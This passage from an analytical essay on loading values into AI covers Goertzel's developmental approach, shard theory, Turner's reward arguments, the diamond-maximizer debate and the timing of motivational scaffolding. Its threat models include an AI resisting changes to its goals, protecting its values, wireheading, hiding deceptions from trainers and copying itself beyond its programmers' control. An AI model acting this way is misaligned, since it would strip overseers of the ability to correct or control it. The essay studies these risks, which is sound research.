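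A commenter under *Superintelligence 20* challenged the first reason. If people keep their accretion mechanisms because they are poor utility maximisers, the commenter asked, why assume that an AI would be a better one? A reply listed six reasons why people might appear not to interfere with these mechanisms, several of which overlap with Bostrom's. It added that people can't inspect their final goals well enough to know what they would want to preserve, and that they underestimate how much their values have changed and will change. They also tend to approve of past changes because those changes produced their current values. According to the reply, people who do want to keep a value often protect it through confirmation bias, or by joining a group that makes it hard to change their minds, without thinking of this as disabling a mechanism.

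The same participant thought that an AI which people understood well enough to design would probably have fewer of these properties. That condition may not hold, because developers only partly understand how today's language models work. A system like that might also be unable to inspect its own goals, and so not know what to protect. This would make an early shutdown less likely, but it would also make a shutdown at the right time harder to arrange.

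### Raising a machine

Some researchers thought people could raise an AI much as they raise a child. Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj wrote *Stages of Ethical Development in Artificial General Intelligence Systems* for a workshop at the AGI-08 conference in 2008. A related theory of cognitive development, loosely based on the psychologist Jean Piaget's, describes an AI progressing through infantile, concrete, formal and reflexive stages. Goertzel and Pitt later recommended teaching ethics to an AGI through rich interaction suited to its stage. A system that can't yet follow an abstract argument would learn little from a lecture on justice, but it might learn from seeing how someone reacts when it breaks a promise.

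The teachers' conduct would matter too. Bugaj and Goertzel, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, asked how people should treat early AGI systems as well as what to teach them. They suggested that an ethical intelligence should act on coherent principles that its own experience exemplifies. If its teachers praised honesty but regularly lied to it, its experience would contradict the lesson.

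Goertzel and Pitt proposed letting an AGI control characters in online virtual worlds, so that it could get ethical feedback from many people at once. The system might give more weight to feedback from players whom others accept, based on, for instance, how often others come back to talk to them. This would provide far more social experience than a laboratory could, though the system might learn from popular players to be charming rather than kind.

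Goertzel and Pitt's early OpenCog agents had simple motives that resemble the starting preferences in Bostrom's model. The agents wanted enough energy, the company of other agents, and "certainty", which encouraged them to explore and learn to predict their surroundings. Goertzel and Pitt had not chosen these motives to make the agents friendly, and were still studying how such motives interact. For more advanced systems, they preferred explicit and fairly stable top-level goals, from which the AI would derive its own subgoals, partly with its teachers' guidance. One of the top-level goals would be to understand the others better. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel explained that the wording of such goals should point an AGI towards general concepts in human culture, not control it precisely as a temperature setting controls a thermostat. This avoids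 having to define every word in code, but it depends on the AI understanding those concepts roughly as people do.

Goertzel, in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016), argued for this kind of upbringing in direct opposition to Bostrom. His Value Learning Thesis is that if people teach human values to an AGI interactively as its intelligence rises towards the human level, it will probably adopt them genuinely. Despite the name, this is closer to accretion than to what Bostrom calls value learning, because the AGI comes to hold the values itself. Goertzel considered the thesis more solid, and more relevant to the AGIs people would actually build, than Bostrom's claims that almost any goal can accompany high intelligence and that most goals lead to similar instrumental ones.

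Part of the argument came from Richard Loosemore, whose paper Goertzel discussed in an earlier IEET essay. Loosemore argued that if people teach an AGI certain values, and it behaves as if it has them in many contexts, it probably has them in all contexts. Goertzel noted that intelligent machines with terrible goals could still exist, since the argument concerns only machines raised in a particular way.

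Interactive teaching has an advantage over testing a finished system because it begins while the system is too weak to plan a convincing pretence, and teachers can correct mistakes as they appear. But an AI that isn't pretending could still learn the wrong lesson, as in the rocking horse example, and fail to generalise as a person would. Whether Goertzel's first thesis is true therefore depends on the accretion mechanism inside the AGI, which Bostrom doubts anyone knows how to build.

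Goertzel's second thesis bears on the stopping problem. His Value Evolution Thesis is that an AGI which starts with human-like values and repeatedly modifies itself will end up in roughly the same future states as a population of people who gradually increase their own intelligence, for example through brain modification. If so, its makers might not need to freeze its values at a particular moment, because they would change much as the enhanced humans' values would, though this is reassuring only if we expect those humans to turn out well.

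Goertzel acknowledged that both theses were far from proven. He applied them to his own project, OpenCog, in *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015), when its developers had implemented only part of its comprehensive design and nobody could be sure how well the full system would work.

Goertzel and Bostrom also had different standards for success. Goertzel and Pitt thought that nobody could guarantee a friendly AGI, so they looked for ways to make one "significantly more likely than not". That aim is sensible if people can correct a system that turns out badly, and Goertzel and Pitt recommended that an AGI's early self-improvement be slow and closely involve people. Bostrom expects humanity to get only one chance with a superintelligence. If so, a method that works 70% of the time would be far too risky.

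When Stefik and Price (2024) reviewed developmental AI in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, researchers had built embodied systems that start with some innate abilities and learn more by interacting with the world and with people, but none had surpassed the abilities of a child younger than a toddler. Stefik and Price describe a toddler who sees his father struggling with an armful of presents and opens the closet door for him. To do the same, a machine would have to work out what the father wants, why he is about to fail and how it could help. The systems also lacked the speech and nonverbal communication through which children learn much of what adults teach them, so they were not yet ready for the moral education that Goertzel had in mind.

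## Shard theory: values as learned responses to reward

Bostrom argued that some mechanism in people turns experience into new final goals, but he could not say how it works. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that the mechanism is mostly ordinary learning from reward. Pope was then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. They called their account shard theory and developed it with Charles Foster and Logan Smith in a sequence of forum essays, *Shard Theory* (2022). Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), described it as a perspective on alignment that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

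A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in certain contexts. According to shard theory, a person's values consist of many shards, which past rewards have built up.

### From a sip of juice to a liking for juice

Pope and Turner's main example, in *The shard theory of human values* (2022), is a baby with a pouch of juice. They assume that most of the baby's cortex starts out with roughly random connections. The cortex constantly learns to predict what the baby will sense next, and gradually builds a model of the world. The genes supply some simple reward circuits, one of which responds to sugar on the tongue. That circuit can't recognise a juice pouch, because the brain has to learn what a pouch is.

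At first the baby waves her arms, and by luck the straw ends up in her mouth. The sugar sets off the reward circuit. Her brain then has to determine which recent activity to strengthen, a step called credit assignment. *Shard Theory: An Overview*, a forum post from a research training programme, suggests that the brain's rule could be very crude, such as strengthening any activity that occurred in the last 30 seconds but not just before then. This rule would strengthen the baby's reaching for the pouch, and also a leg kick that happened at the same time. Over many sips, reaching keeps leading to juice and kicking doesn't, so the reaching grows stronger while the kick fades or survives as a tic.

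The baby now has a simple heuristic of reaching for a pouch when it is in the middle of her view. If the pouch is behind her, the heuristic does nothing. Similar rewards later add other responses, such as turning her head, crawling towards the pouch, or crying until someone brings it. Together, all of these make up her juice shard.

Her model of the world improves at the same time. As a toddler, she can remember that there is juice in the fridge and imagine walking to the kitchen. Her juice shard responds to imagined juice as well as juice she can see, so it favours plans that she expects to end with juice. If the kitchen door is shut, she may go round through the hall. She now behaves like someone who wants juice, although neither her genes nor her parents specified juice as a goal.

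Other shards favour other plans, and Pope and Turner describe them as bidding against one another. The metaphor makes shards sound cleverer than most of them are. Pope and Turner estimate that a typical shard pursues a goal only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does. A simple formula, which is not theirs, captures the idea:

score(p | c) = Σ aᵢ(c) × vᵢ(p)

Here p is a plan, c is the present situation, aᵢ(c) is how active shard i is in that situation, from 0 to 1, and vᵢ(p) is how strongly the shard favours the plan. Suppose the toddler's juice shard gives 6 to going to the kitchen, and a shard for company gives 4 to staying with her father. If she has just seen an advertisement for juice, the juice shard might be active at 0.9 and the company shard at 1. The kitchen then scores 5.4 against 4, and she goes. At bedtime, with nothing to remind her of juice, the juice shard's activity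 might be 0.2, so the kitchen scores 1.2 and she stays. Her choice changes because the situation does, whereas an ordinary utility function would rate the same two outcomes identically on both occasions.

Pope and Turner use this dependence on context to explain some inconsistencies in how adults behave. Someone who would ruin an expensive coat to save a child drowning in front of them may not give the price of the coat to save a child abroad. On their account, the shards that make people help others formed in encounters with people nearby, so seeing the drowning child activates them far more strongly than reading a charity's letter. CHAI's short summary *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) applies the theory to friendship. A friend's smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke.

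Much of this has precedents. One reader of the essay pointed to the lamprey, a jawless fish. Separate regions of its brain control behaviours such as fleeing or tracking prey, and each sends a signal to the striatum, which lets the strongest one through. Another reader thought most of the true claims in shard theory had already appeared, under different names, in older research on prediction in the brain. These precedents make the general picture more believable, but they give less support to the newer claim that crude rewards are enough to produce adult values.

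The theory also has trouble explaining some ordinary experiences. Suppose the toddler grows up and learns at thirty that years of juice have damaged her teeth. She may come to like it less, although it tastes as sweet as ever and nothing unpleasant happened when she drank it. Her sugar circuit can't detect the damage to her teeth. *Shard Theory: An Overview* admits that the theory has no good account of how people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older. People also learn many values through language. A child can learn that the last pouch belongs to her sister because someone tells her so, and it isn't obvious how much of that lesson comes from reward.

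### How close this comes to associative value accretion

Both accounts start from simple innate material, but Bostrom allows that people's dispositions to acquire new values may be complicated. Pope and Turner assume only crude rewards and a general ability to learn. If they are right, reinforcement learning, which is a standard technique, would already give an engineer most of the parts of an accretion mechanism, though the engineer would still have to choose the rewards.

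In both cases, the content of the values comes from experience. A baby who grows up without juice will not form a juice shard, just as Harry would not have loved Sally if he had never met her. In shard theory, the order of experiences can also matter a great deal. A child who already goes to the kitchen for juice will encounter other things there and may be rewarded for some of them, so her early values influence which values she forms later.

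The theory is most useful to Bostrom's proposal in explaining how a value becomes attached to a learned concept, which he left open. He thought some innate mechanism must steer people towards caring about persons and not flowerpots. Pope and Turner propose that values attach to concepts the brain was using when reward arrived. The toddler's concept of juice was active each time sugar reached her tongue. Similarly, her concept of her father was active when he fed her, warmed her and played with her, while the flowerpot on the windowsill had little to do with these rewards. On this account, the genes don't need to locate the concept of a person. Turner argued from the case of people born blind that genes probably couldn't do so.

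The accounts differ more over what a final goal is. The earlier formula for Harry's love gave Sally's welfare a fixed weight, c. In shard theory, c would rise when Sally was in the room and fall when Harry was absorbed in his work, and he would have no single goal behind all his choices. *Shard Theory: An Overview* still connects shards to utility functions, treating a set of shards as a compressed version of a complete ranking of possible worlds, which is far too large for a brain to hold. If the shards negotiated perfectly, their combined behaviour would look much like maximising one blended utility function. But people's shards negotiate badly, which is why someone can spend weeks avoiding bars and then drink all night after walking into one.

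Shard theory also predicts that an agent will start to protect its values before it can rewrite its own workings. Most people know that heroin would be intensely rewarding, but most avoid it because they foresee that the reward would strengthen a desire for heroin until it crowded out everything else they care about. *Shard Theory: An Overview* also describes a student who turns down a prestigious law school because she dislikes her own egotism and expects the school to make it worse. The woman who has started to worry about her teeth might likewise stop keeping juice in the house. These people protect their values by avoiding certain experiences rather than by altering their brains directly, as Bostrom noted people do when they keep away from bad company. An AI that chose its own experiences could do the same, so preventing it from editing its code might not be enough to keep its values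 open to change.

Shard theory resembles associative value accretion in these ways, but there is no evidence that Pope and Turner took the idea from Bostrom. CHAI traces shard theory to reinforcement learning and to predictive processing, the view that the brain is constantly predicting its own input. Turner's main essay on reward doesn't mention Bostrom, and when he later quoted *Superintelligence*, he was attacking a passage on reinforcement learning.

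### Reward as a cause of values

Bostrom kept accretion separate from reinforcement learning because he thought a reinforcement learner's final goal is always reward. Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) quotes Bostrom's warning that such systems tend towards wireheading as they become more intelligent. Wireheading means obtaining reward directly, for example by seizing control of the reward signal, instead of doing the task. Turner called the passage "nonsense".

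Turner gives his reasons in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. The toddler would be one if she reliably chose a button that set off her sugar circuit over a pouch of juice that didn't. Turner argues that learning from reward does not generally produce reward optimizers, because reward causes an agent to value things, and those things need not include reward itself.

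The mathematics of a simple learning method, REINFORCE, makes the distinction clearer. A neural network receives a situation s and gives a probability π(a | s) to each possible action a. After it takes an action and receives reward R, the training program changes the network's adjustable numbers, θ, by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

where α sets the size of the step and the last term is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Suppose a very small network, with one adjustable number, reaches for a juice pouch 10% of the time. With α and R both equal to 1, one rewarded reach raises the probability to about 21%, and a second raises it to about 37%. The reward appears only in the training program's calculation. The network reaches for juice more often, but it doesn't need any representation of R, just as the toddler doesn't need to know that she has a sugar circuit.

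Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. He later corrected this because the formula guarantees only that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. Several different changes inside the network could have that effect, so a developer who tries to load values by rewarding the right behaviour does not thereby choose the motive behind it.

Suppose the toddler, a few years older, finds the button and understands what it does. Her past rewards strengthened thoughts about juice, fridges and kitchens, but none about the button. She can also foresee that pressing it would make her want to press it again and care less about juice. She still values juice, so she has reason not to press it. Turner thinks similar reasoning would keep most intelligent systems from wireheading. But a baby who pressed the button by accident would be rewarded for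 pressing it, so Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the system can predict its effects.

Some readers replied that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce systems that want reward. Turner answered that training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the toddler gets juice only in a room with blue walls, every reward for finding juice is also a reward for finding blue walls. He added that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. This is a good reply to the claim that reward must become the goal, but it also means that a developer can't tell from the rewards alone whether the system has come to value juice, blue walls or something nobody thought of.

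Turner's own examples also show that people care somewhat about reward. He suspects that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure. He expects intelligent agents to value reward to some degree, but as a secondary motive.

How widely the argument applies depends on the algorithm. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods like REINFORCE, which adjust behaviour directly. Other systems learn to predict the reward from each course of action, then search for the course with the highest prediction. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, chooses its moves partly this way. Critics objected that such systems do aim at reward, or at a prediction of it, and that Bostrom was not writing about REINFORCE. Both sides seem to be right about the systems they have in mind, because a network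 that is only adjusted using reward may not search for it, even though a system built to do so will.

Language models weaken one of Turner's original arguments. He reasoned that an agent would form other values first because it would know nothing about reward early in its training. A language model has already learned from text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before developers start to reinforce its behaviour. Thoughts about reward could therefore be present from the start, and training could strengthen them. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it unprompted. He says a system would prove him wrong if, after such training, it tampered with its reward and chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied situations. A model that cheats on a programming task by writing in the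 expected answers would not count, because it may care about passing the tests and not about the number used in training.

*Superintelligence 20* summarises the hope that reinforcement learning could load our values into a machine by rewarding it for acting on them until it learns them. If Turner is right about even some systems, this hope is more reasonable than Bostrom allowed, because reward could then serve as a mechanism for value accretion. But Pope noted that an AI indifferent to reward might still want to control the reward button, to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values.

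### Growing a desire for diamonds

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner described how a developer might use these ideas to train an AI that wants to make diamonds. A diamond is much easier to define than happiness, so the exercise separates the problem of giving an AI a chosen value from the problem of choosing one. Turner would be satisfied if the AI made a lot of diamonds, even if it also cared about other things and made fewer than physically possible.

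The system first learns to predict a large body of recorded data, and in doing so forms many concepts, including that of a diamond. It then learns to imitate people, which gives it a range of sensible behaviours. Next it controls a robot, and its trainers reward it for approaching and collecting diamonds. They begin early and vary the surroundings, so that the diamond is the most consistent feature of the rewarded situations. The reward corresponds to the sugar on the baby's tongue, and the diamond to the juice.

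If this works, the system forms a diamond shard, which influences more of its plans as it becomes more capable. Eventually it understands that further training could change what it wants. Turner expects it to protect its interest in diamonds from then on, including in any more intelligent version of itself that it helps to build. He relies on the same motive, goal-content integrity, that makes motivational scaffolding dangerous. The trainers don't have to remove an earlier final goal, because they start to build the intended value as soon as the system has the concept for it. But they lose the pause in which a scaffolding team could check the system's concept of a diamond before making it a goal.

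Nate Soares of MIRI replied in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022). He thought that training a robot to find diamonds would produce a robot that moves towards diamonds but never learns to think very well. To make it intelligent, the trainers would have to set it harder and more varied problems, and the rewards for solving those would create other goals, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. He also expected the robot's interest in diamonds to differ from what the trainers intended. It might care about glittering things, stones cut in a particular style, or being near diamonds rather than diamonds existing. Soares saw no reason to expect that the robot would end up wanting diamonds once it reflected on this mixture of goals and tried to make it consistent.

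John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the mistakes people make when judging whether something is a diamond usually follow a pattern. If the trainers reward the robot for a convincing piece of glass, valuing whatever people take to be a diamond fits its rewards better than valuing diamonds. Similarly, a toddler who hides an empty pouch and says she hasn't had any juice may be given another, which reinforces the lie along with everything else that led to the reward. Her parents can correct this if they find the pouch, but trainers may never find what an AI system hides.

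Turner and Soares both expect the finished system to have many values, so they disagree mainly about what happens to those values. *Shard Theory: An Overview* is optimistic about partial success. If an AI had some shards that cared about people among many strange ones, those shards could bargain for human interests, and even a small share of an enormous future might be worth a great deal. This assumes that the good shards survive as the AI becomes more intelligent and more consistent, which Soares doubts.

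### How many values could become one

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an account of how that change might happen in *Value systematization* (2023). Value systematization is the process by which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Suppose the girl who likes juice also comes to like grapes and lollipops. She could keep liking each one separately, or she could start to want sweet things in general and see juice as one example. Wanting sweet things in general is simpler and helps her choose among foods she has never tried. It can also change her attitude to juice, because if she wants sweetness, a tablet of artificial sweetener might do just as well.

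Ngo compares this with the progress of science, where a general law replaces separate rules and explains why each worked. He also points to small neural networks that learn arithmetic. Some first memorise the answers to individual sums, and after much more training switch to a general method that gives the same answers. His main human example is utilitarianism. Most people care about their friends, dislike cruelty and want promises kept. A utilitarian may come to regard these as ways to increase total welfare, and then be willing to break a promise when doing so would increase welfare more.

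Pope and Turner's original essay on shards described them as just collections of smaller shards. In *ricraz's shortform*, a page of brief notes under his forum name, Ngo objected to the word "just". He thinks the theory is valuable because it allows a gradual range from simple heuristics to full agents, and helps explain how a combination of heuristics could become an agent.

*Shard Theory: An Overview* describes moral reflection somewhat differently, as a search by the shards for a common rule that satisfies each shard in the situations where it is active. Many rules could do this, and what a rule implies in other situations doesn't affect which one the shards settle on. A rule that fits everyone's intuitions about promises and cruelty could therefore still recommend something appalling, such as replaying one minute of bliss for ever, in a case nobody has met.

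Both accounts suggest a danger that testing would miss. An AI might have a sensible collection of separate values while its developers watch it, then unify them once it is better able to reflect. The unified value could agree with the old ones in every tested case but differ from them elsewhere. Ngo presents this as a hypothesis, and evidence from humans gives it only mixed support, since most people never become utilitarians or adopt anything equally systematic. A machine that could revise its own thinking more easily might unify its values more than people do, or it might have no more reason than most people to care about consistency.

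### A network with more than one goal

Mini, Grietzer, Sharma and colleagues (2023), including Turner, looked for something like shards in a real network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Other researchers had trained the network, which has about 3.5 million parameters, to steer a mouse through simple computer mazes, rewarding it when the mouse reached a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. The network could therefore have learned to go to the cheese, to go to the top right, or some of each.

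The researchers then put the cheese elsewhere. In some mazes the mouse went to the cheese, and in others it went to the top right instead. Its choice depended on the layout. For instance, it was more likely to go to the cheese if the cheese was close to the point where the two routes divided.

They also examined a layer about halfway through the network, which represented the maze in 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. Eleven of the channels tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers raised a single number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 in the layer, they could often draw the mouse to a place they chose, even with no cheese there. In another experiment, they recorded how the layer's activity differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. When they subtracted this difference, the mouse behaved much as if the cheese had gone. They didn't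 retrain the network for either experiment.

Reward for one outcome had produced two tendencies whose strength depended on the situation, as shard theory would predict. Other theories could also explain the result, because the training never separated the cheese from the corner. The network was also far too simple to plan around its own future values, so the experiment can't test the theory's predictions about self-protection or bargaining.

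The result is also relevant to motivational scaffolding, where programmers have to find a goal inside a system and replace it. Mini and colleagues could find part of a goal and redirect it by hand, but their control was only partial, and the information about the cheese was spread over several redundant channels. A team that changed one channel and concluded that the old goal was gone would have been wrong, even in a network that only navigated mazes. Researchers have since begun to study trained values in language models, which are much larger and acquire most of their concepts before they receive any reward.

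### The objection from heritability

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory's account of humans came too close to treating the newborn mind as a blank slate. Twin and adoption studies have found that genes help explain why people differ in political attitudes, religious commitment and many other values. Miller argued that genetic differences should matter much less than they do if values came from crude rewards that everyone shares, plus each person's own experience.

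The heritability of a trait is the proportion of its variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. A simple version of the calculation is

h² = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

where each r is the correlation between twins of that kind. If identical twins' scores for religious commitment correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3, heritability is 2 × 0.2, or 40%. The calculation assumes, among other things, that both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings. Miller also pointed out that the heritability of many traits rises with age. He took this as further evidence against the theory, because experience accumulates with age too, and one might expect it to make genes less important.

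Turner had already answered a similar objection from a reader of the original essay. He noted that skill at mathematics is heritable, though the genome almost certainly contains no theorems. Genes could produce differences in skill by affecting how quickly certain brain regions learn or how their connections are arranged at the start. He expected heritable values to have similar explanations. For example, one twin's sugar circuit might respond twice as strongly as another child's. Her identical sister's would respond just as strongly, so both might grow up loving sweet things although neither inherited the concept of juice. The rise in heritability with age may also have an explanation consistent with Turner's view. As children grow up, they choose more of their own surroundings, and a child with a slight inborn taste for company will seek out experiences that strengthen it.

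This reply succeeds against the claim that heritable values must be written into the genome, because heritability measures what explains differences between people and doesn't show how any one person's values form. But given Miller's evidence, shard theorists still can't treat the innate part as a few crude rewards that are much the same in everyone and leave the rest to upbringing. Small inherited differences between children with normal brains seem able to change what they care about as adults, even among siblings raised in the same home. A developer who hoped to grow human values in a machine would therefore need to get the strength of the rewards and the settings of the learning process right, as well as the lessons, and nobody has measured those settings in people.

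## Can a system understand human values before it can resist a change of goals?

Programmers who use motivational scaffolding have to change a system's goals after it can represent the new ones but before it can block the change. Bostrom thought the system "might be expected to resist" the change.

### What sets the length of the period

Let r be the month in which the system first represents the successor goal well enough, and b the month in which it could first block the change. Let d be the number of months the programmers need to find the concept, check it and connect a goal to it. The plan works if

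r + d < b

Suppose the pi calculator forms a good concept of happiness in month 10 and becomes able to stop its programmers from changing its goal in month 16. The programmers have six months to find that concept and make it the system's goal. They succeed if this takes four months but fail if it takes eight, even though the system understood happiness before it could resist. Better tools for reading the system's concepts that save the programmers a month therefore help as much as a month's delay in the system's ability to resist.

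How long the programmers have to change the system's goals depends on how quickly its ability grows. If understanding happiness takes an ability of 40 on some scale and blocking the programmers takes 70, a system that gains one point a week gives them 30 weeks. A system whose ability doubles every week gives them less than six days.

In the forum essay *Varieties of Doom* (2025), John David Pressman argues that AI progress has been more gradual than people around MIRI once expected. He rejects the idea that an AI would spend only about 30 seconds at the human level before surpassing it. He thinks AI is limited more by computing power than by clever design. If so, a system at the human level would need more chips as well as better code to become superintelligent, and chips take time to obtain and are hard to hide.

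A single scale of ability is too simple, though, because understanding happiness depends mainly on concepts, while blocking a change of goals also depends on planning and on access to the right computers. Pressman describes an intelligent agent as a system that predicts combined with one that searches for plans. He argues that the search makes goals hard to change, because an agent that plans further ahead loses more if its goals change along the way.

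For example, the pi calculator produces 1,000 digits a day, and its programmers intend to change its goal in a week. If it plans only five days ahead, it doesn't consider the digits it would lose. If it plans a year ahead, it expects to lose 358 days of work, or 358,000 digits, and has a reason to resist. Programmers who can give a system rich concepts without making it plan far ahead have more time to change its goals before it resists, which is why Bostrom suggested holding back its strategic abilities.

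There might also be no period when an AI understands human values but cannot yet resist a change of goals. An AI that had learned a lot about computers and little about people could copy itself to another machine without understanding why a bereavement is sad. By the time it understood happiness, its programmers might no longer control every copy.

### Early arguments that understanding comes first

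In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov argued that an "infant" AGI can't form dangerous instrumental goals because it has no model of the world in which to express them. For example, a system with no concept of an electricity supply can't plan to defend one. They concluded that an AGI's values and capabilities should grow together, with only as much safety at each stage as its abilities require.

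Potapov and Rodionov's design uses reward only to start this process. The system first learns which simple states of the world lead to reward, and comes to value those states themselves. As it forms more abstract concepts, its teachers use the values it already has to build new ones. Potapov and Rodionov compared this to how parents raise children, mostly by appealing to what the children already care about instead of giving them direct physical pleasure or pain.

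Researchers tested a small part of the idea in simulated environments with ten levels of five states each. An agent received ordinary rewards and a "social" penalty of 100 for one forbidden action. After a training period, the researchers removed the penalty and changed the ordinary rewards at random. In the first environment, the rate of bad states was then 30.2% for a standard learning agent and 2.1% for an agent that kept its earlier estimates as an internal source of value. An agent that still received the penalty also had a rate of 2.1%. In a second environment, the rates were 78.4% for the standard agent and 8.9% for the one that kept its estimates.

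The experiment suggests that a value taught early can still guide behaviour once the teaching stops. It doesn't test the claim about infants, since none of these agents could obstruct the researchers.

That claim is plausible for a very young system, but scaffolding needs the protection to last until the system understands happiness. To understand happiness, the system needs concepts of people, of what they want and of what they are likely to do. With those concepts it can also form the thought that its programmers want to change it. The system would be safest if it learned about people in general well before it learned about its own situation.

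Ernest Davis gave a different reason to expect understanding early. In the review that *Superintelligence 20* quotes, he argued that understanding ethics as people now conceive of it is "one of the easier problems facing AI". A machine needs this understanding to follow an ordinary story. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be extremely good at manipulating people, and Davis replied that a machine that seemed completely amoral would be bad at this. Davis also thought Bostrom was inconsistent in using the complexity of vision to show how hard it is to specify values while assuming that AI researchers would solve vision.

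If Davis is right that skilled manipulation requires an understanding of morality, a system must acquire that understanding before it becomes a skilled manipulator, or at the same time. This helps scaffolding if persuasion is the main way an AI could resist a change of goals. But an AI could also resist by copying its files, which requires no knowledge of morality. The understanding might also come only just before the manipulation, leaving programmers very little time to change the AI's goals.

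Davis then suggested a goal for such an AI. Its makers would choose a group of admirable people, all of them dead so that the AI couldn't manipulate their preferences, and tell it: "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The AI would learn about them from their biographies. Davis offered this as a minimum standard that would prevent an AI from exterminating or enslaving people, and acknowledged that it would be impossible until AI had a very powerful understanding.

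One reader in Grace's discussion objected that if the instruction identified these people as the ones described in certain books, the AI could rewrite the books. Another replied that designers could avoid this by making the AI care about the actual people and not the record of them. Neither comment addresses the larger gap in the proposal. An AI could predict exactly what Abraham Lincoln would have disapproved of and still have no wish to avoid it. Davis thought it would be easy to get from predicting disapproval to wanting to avoid it, but Bostrom doubted this.

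In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tried to connect understanding with motivation. He argued that a superintelligence that has to learn a complex final goal must in effect reason about its own goals, and that this reasoning could turn out to be ethical. The argument may apply to a machine whose makers want it to learn what happiness is. It gives little reason to expect ethical behavior from a machine built to calculate pi, because that machine's final goal is simple and it doesn't need to work out what the goal should be.

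### What language models changed

When Davis and Bostrom wrote, no machine understood ordinary language well. Some researchers expected that ability to arrive very late. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised the remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that had been true, there would have been very little time for scaffolding, because a machine that could understand the sentence "make people happy" would have been nearly capable of taking over the world.

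In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett quotes that exchange and argues that the opposite happened. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant, although it was nowhere near controlling the planet. Barnett also quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language ability so early.

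Barnett's claim is about obtaining a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person can. This task is intermediate between getting an AI to understand human values and getting it to care about them. Understanding alone would not provide such a function, because an AI might understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or refuse to answer. Barnett thought that developers would soon be able to describe an outcome to a language model, ask how good it was, and use the answer. His argument is narrower than many readers thought, since he doesn't claim that people at MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them.

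His opponents replied that the hard part had always been making an AI care about human values. Nate Soares recalled that people in earlier debates had assumed an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what it needed to know about value. But he granted that language models remove one possible reason for pessimism, which was that humanity might be completely foreign to a mathematically simple seed AI with little exposure to people. This is a substantial concession for scaffolding, because programmers using that method have to wait for such a system to learn about people.

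Barnett answered with examples of MIRI researchers treating values as hard to specify too. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares explained that this goal left out other things Mickey cared about. The broom is fully motivated to do what it was told, so the failure is in how the goal was specified. Reviewing his own essay a year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording but kept this view. He thought that people around 2015 had mostly imagined an AI pursuing a slightly wrong goal to the letter, and that current language models usually don't fail in this way.

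Another essay that Barnett quotes describes something very close to a scaffold goal that replaces itself. Bensinger imagined telling a seed AI to discard its original values and become friendly once it was clever enough to understand what "friendly" meant. He objected that programmers would have to write the instruction in code, and that no "ghost in the machine" would understand what they meant by it. Pressman replies that the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, supplies such a ghost. A developer can now write the instruction in English, and the model will understand roughly what it means. This makes Bensinger's objection much weaker, although understanding the instruction still doesn't give a model the motivation to follow it.

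### What Bostrom expected

Pressman writes that, contrary to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, AIs will probably understand, before they become superintelligent, what people mean by the goals they give them. As evidence, he cites Bostrom's discussion of an AI that has the goal "make us happy" and puts human minds into a loop of endless bliss. Bostrom wrote there that "the AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant."

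A commenter on *Varieties of Doom* objected that this quotation "says the opposite" of what Pressman needs. The commenter is right about the quotation, since Bostrom was describing an AI that understands what its programmers meant but does something else.

Pressman has a better case if his claim is about timing. Bostrom's superintelligence understands happiness at the end of its development, but its programmers had to define happiness before they had a machine that understood it. *Superintelligence 20* quotes the start of Bostrom's chapter on loading values, where he wrote that an unintelligent agent might be unable to "understand or even represent any humanly meaningful value". This fits Pressman's reading much better than the passage he chose.

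Neither passage shows that Bostrom thought understanding would always come too late. His proposal of motivational scaffolding counts against that reading, since it would make no sense if a system could never represent human values before it became superintelligent. He allowed for a period between those two points but didn't know how long it would be. Language models are evidence that this period can begin early, which makes scaffolding look more practical than it did in 2014. They don't refute his argument that an AI could understand a goal without sharing it.

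### Representing a value, pointing to it and being moved by it

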